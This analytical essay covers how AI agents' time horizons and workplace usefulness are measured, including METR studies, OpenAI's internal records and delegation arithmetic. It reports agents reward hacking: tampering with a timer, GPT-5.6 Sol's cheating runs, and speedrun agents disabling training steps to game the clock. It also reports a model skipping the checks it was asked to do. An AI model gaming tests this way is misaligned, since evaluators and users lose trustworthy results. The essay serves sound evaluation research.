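### When the agent cheats

An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, an agent asked to make a program faster might tamper with the timer. METR's reviewers decide whether to change the scores of suspicious runs.

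How evaluators score runs in which the agent cheated can affect the time horizon more than its honest runs do. The table shows an invented case in which an agent makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four successes through cheating. The horizons assume a slope of 0.6.

| Cheating counts as | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
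| Failure | 3 of 10 | 3 hours |
| No attempt | 3 of 6 | 8 hours |
| Success | 7 of 10 | 21 hours |

The problem was even worse with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. A third way of treating cheating gave 71 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

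Each way of scoring runs in which the agent cheated has a drawback. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the agent couldn't have done the task properly. Leaving them out makes agents look better than they are if they cheat mostly on tasks that are too hard for them. METR didn't regard its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust, and the two higher ones were far beyond the 16 hours that the suite could measure.

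### Whose time is it?

Nathan Witkin's strongest criticism in *Against the METR graph* concerns the human completion times. He calculates that the original study had about three successful attempts per task, from people recruited mainly through METR employees' professional networks. He argues that this group is too small and unrepresentative to stand for software engineers in general.

He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, $50 to $100, which rewards slow work. But METR also paid a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time for the task to anyone who succeeded, and the full rate times that average to whoever was fastest. On a task that averages four hours, someone paid $75 an hour would earn another $75 by taking an extra hour, but could lose the $300 bonus for finishing first. That is a reasonable incentive to work quickly for someone with a chance of being fastest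 but a weak one for everyone else, so some of the recorded times may well be too long.

In its note, METR acknowledges that its choices affect the horizons. Top engineers would be faster than its testers, which would shorten the horizons, while using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would lengthen the human times by about 25%. METR also acknowledges that the testers' unfamiliarity with each project lengthens the times. ErnestScribbler estimated that if METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than they should be by as much as individuals typically differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

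Errors in the human task times that grow with task length could produce or hide a recent change in the trend, but they should have little effect on the long-run doubling time because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. Suppose METR's times for the longest tasks are twice what they should be. Over the full range of 13.3 doublings, that adds one doubling, an error of about 8%. Between one hour and five there are only 2.3 doublings, so the same twofold error would account for over 40% of the progress. Most of the longer tasks in the original suite had only an estimated time and no human baseline, and METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that a systematic mistake in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

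### Tasks that developers also train on

Horizons would also be too long if AI developers trained their models on METR's tasks or similar ones. Witkin notes that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the original suite, have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of similar HCAST tasks that METR used. Eleven of those had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Witkin infers that models had probably memorized some answers. Publication makes that possible, but doesn't show how often it happened or how much it raised the scores.

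In Goel's version of the argument, a company could raise its horizon without any leaked answers, by collecting more practice problems of the kinds HCAST uses. HCAST's published descriptions reveal the topic of every task, and the tasks about as long as the 2025 horizons were mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering. AI companies were already working on those skills for commercial reasons, so a company might raise its horizon this way without thinking about METR, and its models might be no better at other long tasks.

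METR keeps some of its tasks private, and when it tests openly available models it uses only hosting companies that don't retain the data. These measures help against memorization but don't address Goel's argument. The METR note more or less concedes his point, saying that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies build for training, "which is hard." A telling sign of the problem would be a model that improved much faster on METR's usual subjects than on unfamiliar work of similar length.

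The choice of tasks may introduce another bias. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two. If its staff are good at guessing what models will learn next, the suite will contain too many tasks on which models are about to improve quickly.

### A low bar

When METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, some people were alarmed that the model had broken the chart. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, responded that it had done so only at a 50% success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that unreliability is the main problem with such systems and that a chart with a 50% bar doesn't address it. The same tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and even more at 95%.

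METR agrees in its note that some work, where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, is worth automating only above a success rate of 98%. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each length range, of which a model that succeeded 99% of the time would fail just three. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and METR would calculate a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

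METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, and Marcus agrees that the 80% chart has the same general shape. If 80% horizons stay about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, they will reach any given length 2.3 doublings later, which is about nine months if horizons double every four months. So for users who need 80% reliability, Marcus's objection is about timing. The objection is stronger for users who need 99%, because nobody has measured how far the 99% horizon lags behind.

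Marcus's other main complaint is that the chart covers only software work, and METR largely agrees. It found similar horizons for math but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. In the note, METR also says it can't explain why the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, did not predict whether a model would succeed, even though expensive jobs presumably take people longer.

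Witkin thinks METR's main result should have been its chart of success rates on messier tasks. On the messier half of the tasks that take people at least a minute, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. He treats these as the most realistic tasks, and in some respects they are. METR lists several ways its task suite is easier than ordinary work, including that agents don't have to deal with other people and few tasks penalize a single mistake. But the 30% figure covers only models released up to early 2025, and across those models success rates rose about as fast on the messy tasks as on the clean ones. The chart Witkin prefers would have made AI look much less capable at the time, but it would have shown a similar rate of improvement.

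### Passing the tests isn't enough

Automatic scoring may inflate horizons more than any of the above. A program can check whether code gives the right output, but a colleague also cares whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. In *holistic scoring*, a person judges whether the finished work is usable.

METR compared scoring by automated tests with scoring by human review in an August 2025 study, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests that human developers had written. METR then reviewed passing attempts by hand and judged none of them ready to merge. The usual faults were missing tests, poor documentation and code that broke the project's formatting rules.

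The agent's work was still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix an attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take to do the whole task. Counting only work that is ready to merge would miss that benefit, but the repair time also has to be counted. The study covered only eighteen tasks and one old model, so it can't establish how large the gap is in general.

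METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger test. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes METR showed them, all of which their projects had accepted.

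The models, from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as human contributors normally do. Some of the rejected work might have needed only one more round of revision. The study therefore shows that a passing score overstates how often a model's first version is acceptable, but not that the models couldn't do the work.

If people could use exactly half of the passing work at every task length, an agent would need a perfect test score to reach 50% usable work, so in practice it would have no 50% horizon. The real loss probably varies with length, since a one-line fix offers fewer chances to break a project's conventions. Still, the example shows that holistic scoring can do much more than cut METR's horizons by a fixed percentage. METR acknowledges on its results page that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work.

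### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. AI researchers regularly have to choose what to measure, and a design can be clear and feasible but still not worth running.

Press accounts of the result seem to conflict. Newsroom America, summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, writes that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article quotes METR as rating newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR's wording is the better guide, and it describes clear improvement to a barely acceptable level. Both accounts may be accurate if the designs met a minimum standard but METR's staff wouldn't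 have chosen to use any of them.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar weakness on tasks from the company's own employees.

Verbal ratings avoid the problem of automatic scoring, but they can't produce a doubling time. A model that goes from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year may have improved steadily or all at once, and nobody can say how many such steps remain. METR's Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

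## Testing agents on real work

Even METR's more realistic tasks are ones its staff chose or wrote for a test. AI companies have another source of evidence, because their own researchers use agents every day for work they need done. OpenAI published figures from records of this work in September and November 2026.

### OpenAI's internal records

OpenAI uses an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to review the tasks researchers gave coding agents and judge whether the coding agents succeeded. It then sorts the tasks by how long it estimates they would have taken a person. It leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

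If these estimates are usually too high, as GPT-5's were when METR used it to judge transcripts, then OpenAI's "four-hour" tasks take less than four hours and the agents' results are less impressive than they look.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also distort the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Work that seems finished can also contain errors that take people substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

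In November, OpenAI reported that agents' success rate without human help had risen between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from its report that appear in TechRadar and a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are single tasks and others are broad categories, so they may overlap.

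| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

Some of this spread may come from task length, if monitoring requests tend to be small and serving code tends to be a long job. But a single success rate for "research" obscures large differences between kinds of task. A team that mostly watches training runs would have a very different experience with the same agent than a team that mostly writes serving code.

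The success rate also depends heavily on whether OpenAI counts tasks that needed human help. According to the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The November rates count only success without intervention, so an agent that needed a brief correction, such as being told which dataset to use, gets no credit even if it did the rest of the task correctly. If half of all successes still needed some help in October, the 35% rate on the longer tasks would rise to 70% with assisted successes included. This is only an illustration, because the two reports used different methods.

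Researchers evidently find agents useful despite the failures. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at OpenAI's customer prices. When asked hypothetically how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 40%.

### When people change what they delegate

The rise from March to October doesn't measure how much the agents improved. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

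Suppose monitoring made up a fifth of the delegated tasks in March and half in October, and serving code made up the rest. If agents kept succeeding on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, their overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement on either type of task.

Something like this may have happened. According to OpenAI's September report, code for research and infrastructure dominated agent use in January, and technical help and monitoring had grown notably by August. Technical help and monitoring have the highest success rates in the table. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also notes that researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate.

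The mix of tasks can also shift toward harder work. OpenAI says researchers handed over more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on. If people give a better agent harder work, its success rate can stay flat even while it improves quickly. Grouping tasks by estimated human time removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

OpenAI could reduce the problem by calculating a success rate for each kind of work every month and weighting those rates by the March mix. A better test would be to save a sample of real requests, along with the files as they were at the time, and give them to both old and new models. Every model would then get the same tasks, which is the main advantage of a benchmark. This would be hard for requests that depend on a running experiment or a conversation with a colleague.

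Figures from different companies are even harder to compare. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of all its AI research work in August, weighted by human time. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate that covers only the tasks people chose to delegate. An agent could succeed on nearly every task it received and still lead very little of the company's research.

### Nine minutes, sixteen minutes or nine hours

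Google released a chart similar to OpenAI's with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covers only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used both companies' figures to estimate how long a task can be before agents' success rate falls below 80%. He estimated around nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI.

Naam compares these with the horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the past relationship between that index and METR's measurements. The predicted horizons are roughly six hours, 41 times the Google figure, and nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI one. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, overshoots by a factor of more than 100. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or the extrapolations predict.

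We can roughly check this by applying METR's formula to OpenAI's two published bands. We treat the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, which gives one curve for March and another for October.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
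| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure matches Naam's, but partly by luck. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests, and this calculation does not. It also fits a curve to only two points and extends it to tasks much shorter than either. Still, it supports his claim that reliability on short tasks has barely improved.

The 50% horizon, by contrast, grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which isn't far from the rates METR has measured on benchmarks. Agents became much better at long tasks while the curve flattened, so the 80% horizon hardly moved. Progress at work therefore looks slower than on benchmarks at an 80% success rate, but not at 50%. Neither result is firm, since both rest on two points per month and a changing mix of tasks.

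The same curve reconciles Naam's 16 minutes with OpenAI's September announcement that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For a task of 24 working hours, the October curve predicts success about 17% of the time. At that rate, people can find real examples of an agent doing days of work, but the agent fails far too often to be relied on.

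### How much of the gap is real?

Naam acknowledges that an expert might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, and Kwa and colleagues found a difference of 5 to 18 times on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know their own code, we have to lengthen them before comparing them with METR's.

| Newcomer's time divided by expert's time | OpenAI's 16 minutes, in newcomer time | Remaining gap |
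|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 minutes | 33x |
| 5 | 1.3 hours | 6.6x |
| 10 | 2.7 hours | 3.3x |
| 18 | 4.8 hours | 1.8x |

Naam is right that a tenfold difference doesn't close the gap, but it would shrink it from five doublings to 1.7. At one doubling every four months, that is a drop from 20 months of progress to about seven. Which row applies depends on whose time the estimates measure, and OpenAI's description refers only to the time "a human" would take. If that means an engineer from outside the company, the first row applies.

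Selection is harder to correct for because it could bias the results in either direction. Researchers probably delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, which raises the success rate above what it would be on all their work. But the 80% horizon depends on short tasks, and people often do a ten-minute job themselves if explaining it would take five. The short jobs they do delegate may include unusually many bugs that they have already failed to fix. If so, the records make agents look less reliable on short tasks than they are.

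Part of Naam's gap could appear even if OpenAI's figures were completely accurate, because researchers need work they can use, while a benchmark may only require work that passes tests. In its 2025 study of holistic scoring, METR found that none of the agent's work it reviewed was ready to merge.

Ambiguous or impossible requests can greatly shorten an agent's measured 80% horizon. Suppose one request in ten is impossible, perhaps because the researcher forgot to attach a file or a tool was broken. An agent then has to complete 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. Given the slope of the October curve, this would reduce an 80% horizon of one hour to 21 minutes, while the 50% horizon would fall by less than a third. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no agent could exceed 80% at any task length.

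Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for muddled requests and for errors in the agents' tools, and says his conclusions change little. Whether to adjust the figure depends on its use. A manager who wants to know how often delegated work will come back finished should count muddled requests as failures, since people will keep making them. A comparison with METR's carefully specified tasks should exclude them.

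Hardly any of the responses to Naam address these details. Richard Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites the chart approvingly in a dispute with a critic who had pointed to the exponential trends as a reason to expect advanced AI soon. It adds no new evidence.

Naam's general point that benchmark horizons overstate how much work people can hand over is much stronger than his multiple of 33. Plausible assumptions about the human times could, on their own, reduce that multiple to between 2 and 7.

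### Paid projects and professional tasks

Other researchers have collected finished work from people outside AI companies and tested whether agents could have produced it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Each came with the client's instructions, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours.

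Human evaluators compared the agent's result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that passed. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files or incomplete work.

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and engineers. Experienced professionals based its tasks on work from their own jobs, and the tasks took a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when GDPval launched, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.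 By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

The launch results, 2.5% on the freelance projects and nearly half on GDPval, are only weeks apart, so progress in AI can't explain the gap. The work differs. Freelance projects often call for video or three-dimensional models, while many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. An agent that writes well but can't check an animation by watching it will do far better on the second kind of work.

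GDPval's percentage is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties, but it is also easy to misread as the share of jobs, or even of tasks, that AI can take over. Because ties count, equal quality doesn't correspond to 50%. If graders call 20% of pairs a tie and split the rest evenly, the AI scores 60%. All losses count the same, whether the AI's report was slightly less polished or its advice would have harmed the client. The tasks come with their background material, which favors AI.

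These results are about a year old, and newer models would probably do better on both tests. The results are now more useful for showing how much the score depends on the choice of work and the passing mark than for judging today's agents.

ShellBench, a more recent test, tries to include more of the messiness of real work. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the OpenClaw Foundation and its partners gave agents 100 everyday tasks with short requests and workspaces full of emails, calendar exports, receipts and PDFs. On average, even agents with leading models failed to fully complete four tasks in ten. An expense report with one missing receipt counts as a failure, although correcting it may take only a minute.

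### What the same money buys

A success rate doesn't account for what the attempt cost. METR's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an agent and a person would deliver the same improvement. Agents tend to make cheap gains quickly and then get stuck, while people keep finding improvements as the budget grows, so the agent is the better value below the horizon and the person is above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the idea and its early results.

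Suppose a person can make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 spent. For $1,000, an agent makes it 0.8% faster, compared with 0.4% for the person. At $3,000 both reach 1.2%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. At $10,000 the person reaches 4%, while the agent may have stalled at 1.5%. If the agent does no better than the person at any budget, its expenditure horizon is zero.

METR estimated how much work it takes to speed up training in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.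 Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed.

The agents started from a March 2026 version that people had already optimized heavily, and they could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and the AI itself. METR estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

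The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas could be integrated into the project, but considered most of them minor adjustments to settings. The agents also tried to cheat several times. For example, they switched off parts of the training just before the finish, which improved the measured time but would have been useless in practice.

METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of work into the speedrun, so even the highest expenditure horizon is only a little over 1% of that. Agents did poorly even though work with a clear goal and a number to improve should suit them. But the speedrun is unusually hard to contribute to, because skilled volunteers had already found the easier improvements.

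METR stresses that the $2,500 is very uncertain, and the totals give reason to doubt it. A 33-fold speed-up amounts to about 350 successive gains of 1%, so $250,000 works out at roughly $700 for each. Either early improvements were much cheaper than recent ones, or one of the estimates is off. The expenditure horizon depends directly on the cost per 1% gain. If people pay $2,500 per percent, an agent that stalls at a 1.5% gain can't have an expenditure horizon above $3,750. At $700 per percent, the ceiling would be $1,050.

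The study also left out several newer models, including Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. These models may waste less money on dead ends, though nobody can infer their expenditure horizons from other benchmarks.

Most researchers use agents alongside their own work, but METR didn't test that combination. Instead, METR sketched a hypothetical third curve for a person who gives the agent the cheap, promising improvements and does the rest alone. That person should do better than a person or an agent working alone, provided they can tell which improvements to hand over.

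## Turning a success rate into time saved

An agent that completes most of its tasks can still slow down the person who uses it, because someone has to write the instructions and check every result, including the good ones. A simple model shows how these costs combine. A task takes a person T minutes by hand. Instructing the agent and checking its work takes c minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. When it fails, the person notices and does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

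c + (1 − p)T

On average, delegating saves pT − c minutes, so it saves time only when p is greater than c/T. In a made-up example where T is 120 minutes and c is 40 minutes, the break-even success rate is one in three.

| Success rate | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 124 minutes | 0.97x |
| 50% | 100 minutes | 1.2x |
| 80% | 64 minutes | 1.9x |
| 95% | 46 minutes | 2.6x |

Even an agent that never failed would give a speed-up of only 3x, because the 40 minutes of instructing and checking would remain.

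The break-even point also depends on the person. Someone who knows the project well might need only 60 minutes to do the task by hand. With an agent that succeeds half the time, the expected time is 40 + 30 = 70 minutes, so delegating takes the expert 10 minutes longer, though it saves the slower person 20. This is one way to get a slowdown like the one in METR's first trial, where the programmers knew their code unusually well.

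### A time horizon is not a list of tasks to delegate

METR warns that people can't necessarily hand an AI every task shorter than its 50% time horizon. The table shows why, using the invented agent with a two-hour horizon from the section on time horizons. It gives the minutes saved per task, pT − c, under two assumptions about how long instructing and checking take.

| Time by hand | Success rate | Saved if c is always 40 minutes | Saved if c is a third of T |
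|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | −27 | 8 |
| 1 hour | 65% | −1 | 19 |
| 2 hours | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 4 hours | 35% | 44 | 4 |
| 8 hours | 23% | 70 | −50 |
| 16 hours | 14% | 94 | −186 |

If delegating takes the same amount of time for every task, it loses time on the tasks the agent does best and saves the most on tasks the agent usually fails. If the time it takes grows in proportion to the length of the task, the pattern is nearly reversed. The real relationship probably lies somewhere in between. METR says that researchers who want to convert time horizons into speed-ups would have to use screen recordings or detailed logs to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand.

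### The same formula with real figures

Patwardhan and colleagues applied this formula to GDPval, their test of professional tasks. Experts reported that a task took them 404 minutes on average by hand, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a result. If the model takes a few minutes to run, the break-even success rate is about 28%. A result counted as a success if a grader preferred it to the professional's work.

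| Model | Success rate | Model's time alone | Try once, then do it by hand | Keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-4o produced its answers 327 times as fast as the experts and would still have slowed them down.

In the last column, the person asks again until a result is good enough, which takes c/p minutes on average. This is faster than doing failed work by hand when p is greater than c/T, the same condition as before. Retrying therefore helps with the three better models and is much slower with GPT-4o. But c/p assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. METR found that GPT-5 failed in every run on about a third of tasks of around two hours, and retrying would not finish those.

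Starting again from scratch is the worst case for a failed draft. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that if failed drafts took no time to fix, GPT-5's speed-up would be 3.56x, the most this way of working allows while someone reviews every result. The true figure would lie between 1.12x, the worst case, and 3.56x. Other experts who reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, and most often judged it acceptable but weaker. If a firm accepted everything except that 29%, the success rate would rise to about 82% and the speed-up to 2.2x. These figures leave out the time spent writing instructions, which GDPval supplies ready-made, and the consequences of serious mistakes.

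### When errors go unnoticed

If the person checking misses some failures, the clock flatters the agent. Let r be the share of failures that checking catches, and D the time it takes to deal with a missed one later. The expected time is then

c + (1 − p)[rT + (1 − r)D]

In the same example, suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time, checking catches three failures in four, and each missed error later loses ten hours. A researcher timing the task would record an average of 58 minutes, which looks better than the 64 minutes with perfect checking because the person redoes fewer failures. Adding the time lost to missed errors raises the average to 88 minutes. Delegating would still save time unless each missed error lost more than about 20 hours.

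People also make mistakes without AI, so only the additional errors count against it. Lijo divides the time saved per task by the additional errors per task, which gives the most time an error can take to fix before the tool stops saving time overall. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on the misleading case. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by 0.245 gives 47 minutes, so AI saved time overall only if the firm could undo a wrong recommendation to a chief executive in less than that.

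Too much trust in the agent makes this worse. Lijo planted wrong figures in 30% of a set of short briefs and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check the briefs against company filings. When told the true error rate, the model let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. This is weak evidence about people, because the model was following times written into its prompt, though the consultants were also faster and more often wrong.

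### Other work while the agent runs

Waiting for the agent uses up a person's time only if they have nothing else to do. Suppose the 40 minutes in the illustration consist of 10 for instructions, 15 of waiting and 15 for checking. Someone who does other useful work while waiting spends only 25 minutes on the agent, so the break-even success rate falls from 33% to 21%. At a 30% success rate, delegating takes 109 minutes instead of 124, which turns a small loss into a gain. If switching between tasks takes another five minutes, delegating takes 114.

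The same arithmetic limits what a person can gain by running many agents at once. If each two-hour task takes 25 minutes of the person's attention, the speed-up can't exceed 4.8x, even if the agents never fail.

### Why steady progress can feel like a jump

In the illustration, a sensible user never delegates the task, and so saves no time, until the success rate reaches 33%. Above that break-even point, the user always delegates it, and each additional percentage point saves another 1.2 minutes. The user's behavior therefore changes abruptly, while the time saved grows gradually from zero. Someone who tries an agent when it succeeds 25% of the time, gives up, and tries again at 60% will suddenly save 32 minutes per task, even if the agent improved at a constant rate in between.

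The time saved can jump if the user stops checking. In Lijo's model of an ideal checker, checking time falls gradually, and each tenfold fall in the error rate saves the same number of minutes. But in 96% of the reviews where his AI reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked either every figure or none. It checked everything at error rates of 10% and above, and at 2% it skipped checking in about three quarters of reviews. With such a reviewer, a steady fall in errors from 10% to 2% would produce an abrupt fall in checking time.

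Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, analyze a related change, where a worker hands several consecutive steps to AI and checks only the final result. In one of their theoretical examples, a job has an easy step and a hard one, which together take 14 units of time by hand. Below an AI quality of 0.5, on a scale where 1 means it never fails, using AI saves no time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the worker uses AI only for the easy step, and the total time falls to 10.3 units. Above 0.92, handing over both steps together is faster, and the time falls to 4 units. The last 0.08 of quality therefore saves more time than all the earlier improvement.

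### Many small bends make a gradual rise

The tasks in a job have different break-even points, so they become worth delegating at different dates. In another invented example, a job has five tasks that each take 120 minutes by hand. Instructing the agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes for the first task, 40 for the second, and so on up to 100 for the fifth. The agent has the same success rate on all five, and the person delegates a task only when they expect that to save time.

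| Success rate | Tasks delegated | Time for the third task | Time for the whole job | Speed-up for the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 120 minutes | 596 minutes | 1.01x |
| 40% | 2 | 120 minutes | 564 minutes | 1.06x |
| 60% | 3 | 108 minutes | 504 minutes | 1.19x |
| 80% | 4 | 84 minutes | 416 minutes | 1.44x |
| 95% | 5 | 66 minutes | 330 minutes | 1.82x |

A specialist who does only the third task sees no benefit at first and then a rapid improvement, while the gain for the whole job builds gradually. If the job had hundreds of tasks and colleagues adopted AI at different times, even the remaining bends in the curve would be hard to see.

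Success rates also seem to rise gradually across most office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers, who judged AI answers to over 6,000 kinds of text-based task. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of answers that a manager would accept without edits rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Success was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long, a decline about a quarter as steep as the one they found in METR's data.

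On such a flat curve, a small gain in success rate implies a huge gain in time horizon. The same ratings imply that the horizon doubles every 2.7 months, which is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to report success rates. Their tasks came with all the necessary information and required answers of at most 700 words, so the results may not apply to agents working through files for hours.

### From faster coding to more research

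In July 2026, Kwa published a model on METR's site that accounts for how researchers rearrange their time once AI speeds up their coding, like the engineer in the earlier example. The model reflects his own view, and others at METR disagree with it.

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

- U is the *researcher uplift*, the value a researcher produces with AI divided by the value without it.
- β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. The rest, 1 − β, covers everything else, and Kwa assumes AI doesn't speed it up.
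- g is the speed-up per hour of coding.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how well additional code makes up for a shortage of other work.

The outer exponent converts the sum into a multiple of the original output. If σ is below 1, the inner exponent, σ − 1, is negative, so the coding term shrinks towards zero as g grows and the other work limits U. If σ is above 1, the coding term grows without limit. If σ is exactly 1, the formula is undefined, and its limit, g^β, replaces it.

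The table works through an illustration in which coding took half the time before AI and is now ten times as fast.

| σ | Uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Code produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8x | 9% | 1.8x |
| 0.5 | 2.3x | 24% | 4.8x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 50% | 10x |
| 2 | 5.5x | 91% | 18x |

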